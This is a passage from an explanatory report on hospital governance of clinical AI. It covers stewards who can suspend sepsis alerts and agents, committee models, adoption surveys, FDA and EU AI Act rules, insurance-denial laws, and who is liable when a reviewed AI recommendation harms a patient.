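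Suspension should be easy and reversible. If the sepsis alert crosses a limit set at approval, the steward switches it off, tells the wards and starts the substitute plan. The steward should be able to do this without convening a committee, because otherwise a suspect tool would keep running until the committee's next meeting.

Retiring a tool is harder, because nothing forces anyone to act. "We're really good at addition, we're really bad at subtraction," Sudipto Srivastava, chief data and analytics officer of Montefiore, a ten-hospital system in New York, told the same panel as Gautney. Many organisations kept Epic's first sepsis model for years after the better version came out. Some hospitals that Parker and colleagues interviewed schedule audits of every tool so that they can consider removing the useless ones. An expiry date would be stronger, because a tool would stop running unless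 somebody argued for keeping it.

### Extra duties for an agent

An AI agent needs everything a sepsis alert needs, plus a written scope of authority. The steward keeps the current version of that scope and checks the agent's log against it. *AI governance has to follow the work* (Josephson, 2026) argues that systems that take action need explicit boundaries, accountable owners and oversight that continues after approval.

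Ownership is becoming harder to track as agents get easier to make. In March 2026 Epic announced Agent Factory, which lets any member of a health system's staff configure an agent without writing code, according to *The VIBE-HI framework*. A ward clerk could in principle build an agent that contacts patients the next day. The obvious technical safeguard is for the platform to block any agent that lacks an inventory entry, a named human owner or a scope.

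Srivastava also worries about how a hospital's agents will work together. One agent might hold the woman's lisinopril renewal until she has a potassium test while another keeps reminding her to pick up the drug, and each would be acting within its own scope. Ten agents make 45 pairs, so a steward can't test every combination in depth and should begin with agents that contact the same patients or change the same records.

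Someone must also be able to switch an agent off at any hour. The invented clinic's agent proposes about 29 renewals a day. Suppose it works without sign-off, and only the owner, who is away until nine on Monday, can stop it. If a pharmacist finds a serious fault at six on Friday evening, about 75 more renewals will go out before the owner returns. Any clinician or pharmacist on duty should therefore be able to stop the agent, but only the steward should be able to restart it. Some stops will be unnecessary, and the clinic will need staff to handle the waiting patients, but a delayed renewal is usually easier to put right than a dangerous one.

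### One committee or many

A single committee can apply the same standards to every tool, and it can see when two departments are buying the same thing. Safdar's objection is that it becomes a "choke point". At Emory, departments and specialties are setting up their own governance, on the principle that they know best what they need. They send a proposal upwards when it involves any of four triggers:

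- the AI deals with patients autonomously;
- it behaves as an agent;
- somebody has a conflict of interest;
- staff are using AI without authorisation.

The conflict-of-interest trigger is useful, and hospitals could easily forget to include one. But none of the four triggers would apply to a sepsis alert, which is among the more dangerous tools a hospital can buy, because it neither communicates with patients nor takes action. The triggers also depend on departments reporting their own conflicts of interest and unauthorised software. Emory may well have other triggers, but a hospital that copies these four should add one for severe harm.

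Montefiore is changing how it governs AI for the second time in about a year. Its first version, which Srivastava calls governance 1.0, was a small group with the power to decide quickly. But clinical leaders and those concerned with financial return then reached different conclusions about the same tools, which slowed the process again. Governance 2.0 brought them together in one body, which deliberated well but could not decide quickly. Montefiore is now designing governance 3.0, in which low-risk proposals go straight through, medium-risk ones get a light review and only the most complex or expensive ones get a full review.

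Tiering has the same weakness as selective review of cases, because whoever sets the tiers decides which tools nobody will examine. Cost is a poor guide to danger, since a cheap feature added in an update can harm as many patients as an expensive one. Montefiore could check its tiers by fully reviewing a few randomly chosen proposals rated low-risk each quarter.

Many health systems fall between the two models. Parker and colleagues describe some that keep a central register but leave review and monitoring to local teams, and others that handle law and privacy centrally while departments judge clinical performance. A central register with local review seems the best default for a large system, because a department can't withdraw a faulty tool from other wards if it doesn't know they use it. Small hospitals usually centralise everything, and some have governance teams of one to three people.

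Gautney expects the separate AI group to disappear because he thinks AI will be part of every product within 18 months, and everybody in IT will then have to manage it. He is probably right about the products. But IT staff can't tell whether a running system has begun to miss sepsis, so somebody will still have to count the missed cases.

### How many hospitals have this in place

*Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* says that 84% of American health systems have an AI steering committee but only 10% have an automated inventory of the AI running in their clinics. These widely quoted figures are credited there to a 2025 survey by CHIME, an association of healthcare information executives, and Censinet, which sells risk-management software.

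Censinet (2025) described the original survey as covering 51 healthcare organisations, far fewer than "American health systems" suggests. The 84% with a committee is therefore about 43 organisations, and the 10% with an automated inventory is about five. Even if the 51 were a random sample, the true share with a committee could be from about 72% to 92%, and the share with an automated inventory from 4% to 21%. Members of an information-technology association are also unlikely to be typical, and Censinet has an interest in finding that hospitals lack tools. Still, the gap is too wide to be due to chance, and committees are much more common than automated inventories, at least in this group.

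Other surveys had similar results. In a 2025 survey of 233 health-system leaders, reported by HFMA, the association for healthcare finance managers, 18% said their organizations had both a well-developed governance structure and at least an evolving AI strategy. Only half of that group said they had enough resources to implement AI. *The VIBE-HI framework* cites a survey of 650 hospital leaders in which 22% were confident that they could produce a complete record of their AI's activity within 30 days. Without such a record, a hospital would struggle to investigate a case like the woman's lisinopril renewal.

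UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports that, in a survey of just over two dozen leaders, 92% said their health systems evaluate outside AI products before deployment. But some of that testing was informal, and only 44% had a dedicated place to do it. UPMC, a Pennsylvania health system, has built a platform for such testing, so it has a reason to stress these shortcomings.

Clinicians report a less favourable situation than executives do. In March 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 355 physicians and nurses about generative AI, according to TechTarget's *Survey*. About half used it at work every day, but only 27% said their organisation had published a policy on it. Among those who knew of a policy, 22% said it set out what clinicians and AI tools were each responsible for. Some hospitals probably have policies that their staff have never seen, and these do little to protect patients.

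Accreditation might eventually raise these numbers. In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published joint guidance on responsible use. It covers governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, bias and risk assessment, and training. According to Joyce and colleagues, it counts unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses as safety events, so a steward who followed it would record drift before anyone was hurt. The guidance is voluntary, and a hospital does not lose its accreditation merely by ignoring it.

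### Power, money and delay

A steward who can't stop a tool is only an adviser. Parker and colleagues found that some governance groups could veto a tool, while others could only make recommendations. In some health systems, the final decision belonged to whoever was paying for the tool. If a group advised against a tool that leaders badly wanted, the leaders could tell the group to find ways to reduce the risk instead. This can be reasonable, because a limited launch with sign-off may resolve the objection. But if leaders always respond this way, the steward can't refuse a tool in practice.

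A committee at CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals, ended the organization's relationship with a supplier of ambient scribes, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026). The committee has 25 members, including clinical, ethics and finance staff. During contract renegotiations, the supplier couldn't meet CommonSpirit's conditions on the use of patient data. The case shows that a committee can turn down a popular kind of product, but the decision was about a contract, and other suppliers sell scribes. Withdrawing a tool that brings in money and has no substitute would be harder.

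Financial pressure can also weaken a steward who has formal powers. The same executive may have to promote AI, show savings from it and judge whether it is safe. At Rush, a three-person team that matches AI to the health system's business strategy started with billing because insurers were putting pressure on the system's income. That was a reasonable business decision, but the people who make such decisions shouldn't also decide whether to suspend a clinical tool. A steward could report to the chief medical officer or the head of patient safety, and a hospital could publish every case in which executives overruled the steward and explain why.

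Delay is the most common complaint, and there is some evidence for it. Elion's *New Report Finds Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand* (2025) says that committees at prominent American health systems receive almost three proposals for every two they decide. A committee that received 30 proposals a month and decided 20 would have a backlog of 120 after a year, which is six months of work. Waiting can hurt patients if the tool is good. If the new sepsis alert were only as useful as Epic's original one was at Michigan, a six-month wait at the hypothetical hospital would still leave about 12 patients with untreated sepsis and no warning.

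The sepsis alert still needs review, because a bad alert would waste staff time and might lead nurses to ignore the next one. But it's worth spending less time on other proposals to review it sooner. If half of the 30 proposals concern appointment reminders and similar tools, a steward could clear most of those in an afternoon and reserve the committee's next meeting for the sepsis alert.

### Does stewardship help patients?

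Little evidence shows that AI stewardship improves patients' health. Research has mostly produced frameworks. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review with searches up to March 2026, compares existing frameworks and proposes another. Joyce and colleagues say that no organisational procedures for keeping patients safe from AI errors are yet in wide use, which makes it hard to compare hospitals that have them with hospitals that don't.

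The evidence for antibiotic programmes is much better. In a 2017 Cochrane review of 221 studies, Davey and colleagues found that efforts to improve prescribing in hospitals shortened antibiotic treatment by about two days, probably without increasing deaths. They also found weaker evidence that restrictive rules could delay treatment and damage trust between infection specialists and other doctors.

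This is encouraging about the general method, but it is little evidence about AI. Antibiotic teams try to change one kind of decision, usually in one direction, and can measure their success by counting days of treatment. AI stewards oversee tools that do quite different things, and having fewer tools or fewer alerts may be better or worse for patients. The warning about delay and trust probably applies to AI more readily than the benefit does.

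The closest to direct evidence comes from Penda, where AI Consult prevented more treatment errors after managers improved the software, coached clinicians and gave them feedback. A steward would do this kind of work. But clinicians may also have improved with practice, and the later trial found no reduction in treatment failures.

A large hospital group could test stewardship by introducing it at some hospitals before others, in random order. Deaths would be too rare to show an effect, but the group could measure how long each hospital takes to notice and fix a fault. Instead of waiting for a real fault, an engineer could cut the laboratory feed to a hidden copy of the sepsis alert that no nurse relies on, then count the days until somebody asks why the alerts have dropped.

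## Legal duties and liability

An AI steward's powers come mostly from the hospital, but some of the duties come from law. Statutes, regulations and court decisions are binding. Agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issue guidance to explain how they read a statute. The policies of the American Medical Association (AMA) are advocacy for what physicians want the law to become. Headlines can blur these differences. For example, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an AMA issue brief, which did not change anyone's legal liability.

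### When American law relies on the reviewer

In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and the FDA can demand evidence about it before it goes on sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some decision-support software by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The software has to meet four conditions:

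1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

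The fourth condition connects the two meanings of "validation before implementation". Congress let makers skip the government's check on the tool partly because a professional could check each recommendation. Replacing testing with sign-off is questionable if reviewers catch fewer than half of the errors, as they did in most of the experiments with planted mistakes. The condition depends on what the software enables and what its maker intends, so a product can satisfy it even if no doctor ever reads the evidence.

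The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, dates from January 2026 and replaced a stricter version from 2022. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment fell outside the exemption from the device rules, partly because of automation bias. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency could withdraw this enforcement policy without a change in the statute.

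The table applies the four conditions to a sepsis score and to a language model that advises a physician on the woman taking lisinopril.

| Condition | Sepsis score | Language model's advice |
|---|---|---|
| No images or device signals | Probably met if it reads only chart entries, though repeated vital signs may count as a pattern | Met if it reads only text |
| Medical information | Met | Met |
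| Recommendations to a professional | Doubtful, because it gives a risk of one disease and no options | Met if the physician receives the advice, but not if the patient does |
| Independent review of the basis | Doubtful, because staff have little time and cannot see how the inputs produced the score | Depends on whether the physician can check the evidence |

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA used software that alerts staff to life-threatening conditions such as sepsis as an example of a medical device. According to Cognizant's *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), Epic's sepsis alert had already reached hospitals as decision support without FDA clearance, so only the hospitals oversaw it. Guidance doesn't take a product off the market unless the FDA acts on it.

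The language model is the harder case. Suppose it recommends a potassium test, links to the hospital letter that mentions spironolactone, and gives the date of the last blood test. The physician can check this in two minutes, and the software probably qualifies for the exemption. If it gives the same advice in three fluent paragraphs without a link, the physician can judge only whether the argument sounds plausible.

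It seems more sensible to read "basis" as the clinical evidence for a recommendation than as the computation that produced it. The stricter reading would exclude every large language model, because nobody can trace a recommendation through billions of parameters. A physician who takes a colleague's advice can't trace exactly how the colleague reached it either. But reviewing the evidence provided doesn't address omissions. If the model never found the hospital letter, every link it provides may work and the advice may still be dangerous.

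Some products fall outside this exemption even if their output is well explained. Software that reads scans fails the first condition. A chatbot that advises patients and an agent that renews prescriptions alone both fail the third, because neither gives a recommendation to a professional. The FDA may still choose not to act against such a product, as it has signalled in Utah. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the agency is also considering whether AI devices need a new framework, although much of the AI used in health care isn't a device.

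### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires both testing and human oversight of a tool, and neither can replace the other. An AI medical device must also meet the EU's separate rules on device safety and performance. Both laws are binding, but the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The left column of the table summarises what the design must let those people do, and the right column applies this to a hospital with a sepsis alert.

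| What Article 14 requires the system to allow | What this could mean for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Understanding its abilities and limits, and noticing malfunctions | Staff know that it gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count |
| Remaining aware of automation bias | Staff know that colleagues have missed sepsis because no alert appeared |
| Interpreting the output correctly | Staff know what share of flagged patients have sepsis at this hospital |
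| Disregarding, overriding or reversing an output | A nurse can dismiss an alert, and a doctor can treat without one |
| Stopping the system safely | Someone on duty can switch it off at any hour |

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires a deployer, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in the compliance guide *The EU AI Act*. The hospital must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider and the authorities.

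Neither article requires a person to approve every output. Oversight must match the system's risk, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used, so for some tools it may be enough that a person watches the AI and can stop it. A hospital can therefore promise "human oversight under the AI Act" without promising patients that a person will approve every output.

The list of what overseers need doesn't mention time, so a hospital could appoint an experienced physician, train her, give her full authority, and still send her 300 outputs an hour to review. Regulators could reasonably treat time as part of "the necessary support", but hospitals shouldn't wait for a ruling before providing it. The duty on automation bias is also weaker than it sounds, since training did not fully protect physicians from that bias in the Pakistani trial.

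Hospitals must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as Cognizant notes, but errors can take longer than that to appear. A patient on a 90-day supply might collect two renewals before anyone noticed a problem, and a lawsuit could begin years later. Hospitals would do well to keep the logs for at least as long as patients can sue.

Breaking the rules on high-risk systems can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In an EU-commissioned study cited in *The EU AI Act*, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their obligations.

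They now have more time. The guide gives August 2026 as the date for the high-risk duties, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date depends on why the system is high-risk:

| System | Where the Act lists it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage of patients; pricing of health insurance; decisions on eligibility for public health services | Annex III, a list of sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 |
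| AI in medical devices that need an outside safety assessment | Annex I, a list of product laws | 2 August 2028 |

The August 2028 date covers most diagnostic AI. A triage tool that is also a medical device could appear on both lists, and its users should plan for the earlier date. The rules could change again before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of Annex I where the high-risk duties would not apply directly. The Commission argues that device law already covers many of the same requirements, but it contains less about the people a hospital assigns to oversight.

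### Insurance denials

Several American states have passed laws requiring that a person make any decision to deny insurance coverage. Texas Senate Bill 815 (2025) bars insurers and their agents from using AI or another algorithm to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", according to Pierce, in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. An adverse determination is a finding that care is experimental, medically unnecessary or inappropriate. A suitably trained and qualified person must make that finding, and the Texas Department of Insurance may audit how insurers use AI. Pierce writes for the Texas Medical Association, which backed the bill.

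California's Senate Bill 1120 took effect in January 2025. An AMA issue brief describes it as the only state law at the time governing when a health plan may use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. Under the law, AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

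The California law better defines what a review must involve. A doctor who signs denials in batches, as Cigna's reportedly did, cannot have considered any patient's history. The Texas law is stricter about the AI, because its word "partly" could cover software that recommends a denial for a person to confirm. Courts or regulators will have to decide what that word covers. If a program only sorts requests and the reviewer reads each file from the beginning, the reviewer has arguably made the whole decision, but the experiments on automation bias suggest the sorting will influence it.

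Neither law sets a minimum review time. Texas regulators could use their audit power to check which documents reviewers opened and how often those reviewers approved care that the software had marked for denial. An approval rate near zero would be a good reason to investigate.

State insurance laws also leave out many patients. Federal law keeps states from regulating the plans that large employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through their jobs. Medicare, the federal programme for older people, has its own rules. Its WISeR pilot uses AI in prior authorisation, where an insurer decides before treatment whether to pay. Senate Democrats introduced a resolution to roll the pilot back, according to TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth*.

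In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that opposes substituting autonomous or "semiautonomous" AI for physician review in coverage decisions. The AMA wants a physician with appropriate expertise to review these decisions, with audits every year and whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly. Insurers would also have to give the patient and the doctor the clinical logic, sources and version history of any tool used in a denial, according to the AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*.

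None of this binds an insurer unless a legislature or regulator adopts it. The AMA also represents physicians, whose bills insurers sometimes refuse to pay, so it has a stake in making denials harder. Still, the version history would be useful, because a patient appealing a denial needs to know how the software worked at the time of the denial, and the insurer may have updated it since.

California's Assembly Bill 3030 requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. If the physicians who sent faulty drafts unchanged in the message experiment had been treating real patients, those patients would have received the errors without the warning. More recent California laws hold hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, accountable for how AI performs in patient care, according to *What To Expect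 From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws* (Pitts and Hennessy, 2026).

### Who answers for one missed error

Suppose the invented clinic's physician signs the lisinopril renewal, the woman's potassium rises, and she suffers lasting heart damage. In the United States, she could bring different claims against different parties.

A patient suing for malpractice, or professional negligence, would have to show that the physician fell below the standard of care and that this caused her injury. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, define the standard as the care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances. They add that developers may be liable for defective design or failure to warn, and institutions for negligent implementation or oversight. An employer is also generally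 liable for its employees' negligence at work.

According to Kallur's summary, the AMA's non-binding October framework bases responsibility partly on what each party knew and could control. The table applies this to the renewal, using invented facts.

| Party | What it knew | What it could control |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | In tests, the agent often missed drugs started in hospital | The data it searches, and a warning when hospital records are missing |
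| Clinic | Physicians had reported three similar omissions | The review screen, the time allowed, and whether the agent kept running |
| Physician | The summary, and the fact that a full record existed | Whether to open the record, hold the renewal or order a blood test |

On these facts, the developer, the clinic and the physician all did something wrong, but the physician knew the least about the danger. Small changes in the facts would shift the blame. If the developer had clearly warned the clinic about hospital drugs, the clinic would be much more at fault. A physician who had five minutes and a link to the hospital letter would have little excuse, but one who had ten seconds and no access to the record could hardly have prevented the harm.

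The physician's lawyer might cite the message experiment, in which most physicians failed to deal properly with each error. If most competent doctors would have missed the spironolactone, missing it may not have been negligent. That argument has some force, but a common practice can still be careless. Accepting the argument could also leave the woman without compensation unless she can prove a case against the clinic or the developer.

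Proving that case would be difficult. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School told Medical Brief that patients may struggle to get information about how an AI product works, to propose a reasonable alternative design, and to show that the AI caused the harm. The parties may also blame one another, and their contracts may have shifted liability, for example through an indemnification clause, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. If a jury awarded the woman $1 million and held the developer responsible for 60% of it, a clinic that had signed such a clause could have to pay the developer's $600,000 as well as its own share. Michelle Mello of Stanford, who worked on the same report as Cohen, thinks the courts are well equipped to resolve these issues.

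In an Alabama wrongful-death case involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, according to Bettelheim and Owens. Courts in other states don't have to follow this reasoning, but if they do, a sentence about human review in the licence could protect a company whether or not the review works. However, Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim and Owens that courts around the country are concluding that AI companies bear responsibility for what their systems do.

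The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 will make some of this easier for European patients. It treats software as a product and lets people claim for injuries caused by a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They apply to manufacturers and others who supply the product, so a patient who blames the hospital's review would still have to rely on national negligence law.

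### Blamed for following, blamed for overriding

Existing law gives no general answer to whether a clinician is negligent for following a wrong AI recommendation or for overriding a correct one. Hashimoto and colleagues raise this question for surgeons. A clinician who follows a wrong recommendation may have failed to use independent judgment, while a patient who sues can cite an overridden correct recommendation as a warning the clinician ignored.

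Experiments with mock jurors suggest that following an AI's advice and rejecting it don't carry equal liability risks for physicians. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which an AI recommended standard or nonstandard treatment, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more favourably than those who rejected it. When it had recommended nonstandard care, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard treatment got no similar benefit.

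In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| What participants heard about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist had no AI | 56% | 65% |
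| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |
| The AI found it, and participants learned how often its alarms are false | 49% | 73% |

The radiologist looked much worse when the AI had read the scan correctly, even though the scan and the radiologist's mistake were the same. There was little or no protection for the radiologist if the AI had made that mistake too. Radiologists who know this have a reason to act on every flag, including those they believe are wrong, and some patients will have unnecessary scans and biopsies as a result. The study didn't measure the risk of acting on a wrong flag, because it didn't include a radiologist who harmed a patient by doing so.

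Telling participants how often the AI gave false alarms removed the disadvantage in the brain-bleed case. In the lung-cancer case, the drop was small enough to be due to chance. Hospitals should still collect this figure, because a jury that knew how few of the patients flagged at Michigan had sepsis might understand why a nurse dismissed one alert.

Liability may also depend on whether the clinician reviews the case before seeing the AI's result. In a later experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, about 75% of mock jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's result might therefore protect the clinician in court as well as reducing deference to the AI,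 though it takes more time.

The percentages are poor predictions of verdicts because real juries hear experts, look at the evidence and argue with one another, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. But clinicians who believe that overriding an AI is legally dangerous may become defensive even if they are wrong about the risk. Their false overturns may then fall, but their catch rate will probably fall too.

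### When the reviewer absorbs the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over what happened, which protects the system and its makers.

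A clinic might buy an AI agent and promise that a physician will approve everything the agent does, but give the physician too little time or a screen that shows only the agent's summary. Most approvals would turn out well, and the clinic and the developer would benefit from the savings. If one turned out badly, the log would contain the physician's name and the time of the click. The physician would face the lawsuit, and the people who could have fixed the agent would have less reason to do so.

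The last step matters most for patients because liability improves safety only if it falls on someone who can fix the problem. Compensation from the physician's insurer may help the woman on lisinopril, but it won't make the agent search hospital letters.

Reviewers should sometimes be liable. Physicians have licences because patients rely on their judgment, and a signature is worthless if the signer has no duty to read. A physician who has the record, the time and the authority but still approves 200 renewals unread deserves much of the blame, and far more than one who tells the clinic that ten seconds is too short for a review and gets no answer. Reviewers in the latter position should complain in writing, because a written complaint also shows what the clinic knew.

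### What the AMA and the medical boards propose

The AMA published a liability framework in late October 2026 and presented it as a call for "clear accountability". Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and criticises the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts.

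On 9 November its House of Delegates adopted a policy with more specific demands:

- Physicians should have protection from liability when a product injures a patient although they used it as intended.
- They should have the same protection when they choose not to use an AI tool or decline its recommendation.
- The vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable when a defective product harms a patient.
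- Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors should be responsible for harmful errors if they required physicians to use the product.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance data.

NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports the AMA's demands for protection for doctors who decline AI and for a rule on defective products. Bettelheim and Owens report the other demands. Legislatures would have to pass laws before any of these demands could affect a court case.

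The AMA's best example is a plausible recommendation that the physician cannot verify and that is based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. Holding the physician liable for that error would be unfair and would not prevent similar ones. The rule on required products is also reasonable, because staff have no choice when their hospital orders them to use a tool.

The protection for rejecting AI advice is harder to defend. It would remove the fear of liability that the mock-juror studies suggest physicians should have, and they might then overrule more of the AI's mistakes. But it could also protect a physician who ignores a correct warning for no good reason. If AI becomes as accurate as Emanuel and the Khoslas expect, rejections of correct advice will make up a larger share of the remaining errors. A court can already ask whether a reasonable physician would have rejected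 the advice, given what was known at the time. Legislators could write that test into the law and require juries to hear the tool's false-alarm rate, which would protect only careful physicians.

"Used as intended" also needs a definition. If the intended use of a renewal agent includes a physician's review of the record, a physician who signs a renewal without reading the record has not used the agent as intended and should lose the protection. Without that definition, the AMA's policies would give physicians final authority over AI and excuse them from much of the responsibility for it.

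State medical boards, which license and discipline doctors, face a similar question outside the courts. On 12 November 2026, the AMA and the Federation of State Medical Boards released the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability. According to *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (cfelixcpa, 2026), the proceedings set out priorities for modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce. The AMA says its report on the subject examines "fundamental questions" about physicians' responsibility for patient care. Such proceedings can influence the boards, but each board still applies its own state's law.

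The Federation's 2024 guidance on AI, which is also not binding, puts most of the responsibility on the physician. A physician who follows an AI's advice should be able to explain why, and following it without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who departs from the advice should document why. This standard is sensible for one difficult diagnosis, but applying it to the invented clinic's 865 renewals a month would require either much more physician time or copying the same explanations into many records.

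In its contract with Doctronic, Utah agreed not to discipline a provider merely for being the named prescriber. That is fair to a physician who never saw the renewal, but it makes it more important to specify who is responsible. State discipline is also separate from a patient's right to sue. Before physicians stop reviewing each renewal, the state could require the contract to name the party that will compensate an injured patient, and require that party to show it has the insurance to do so.
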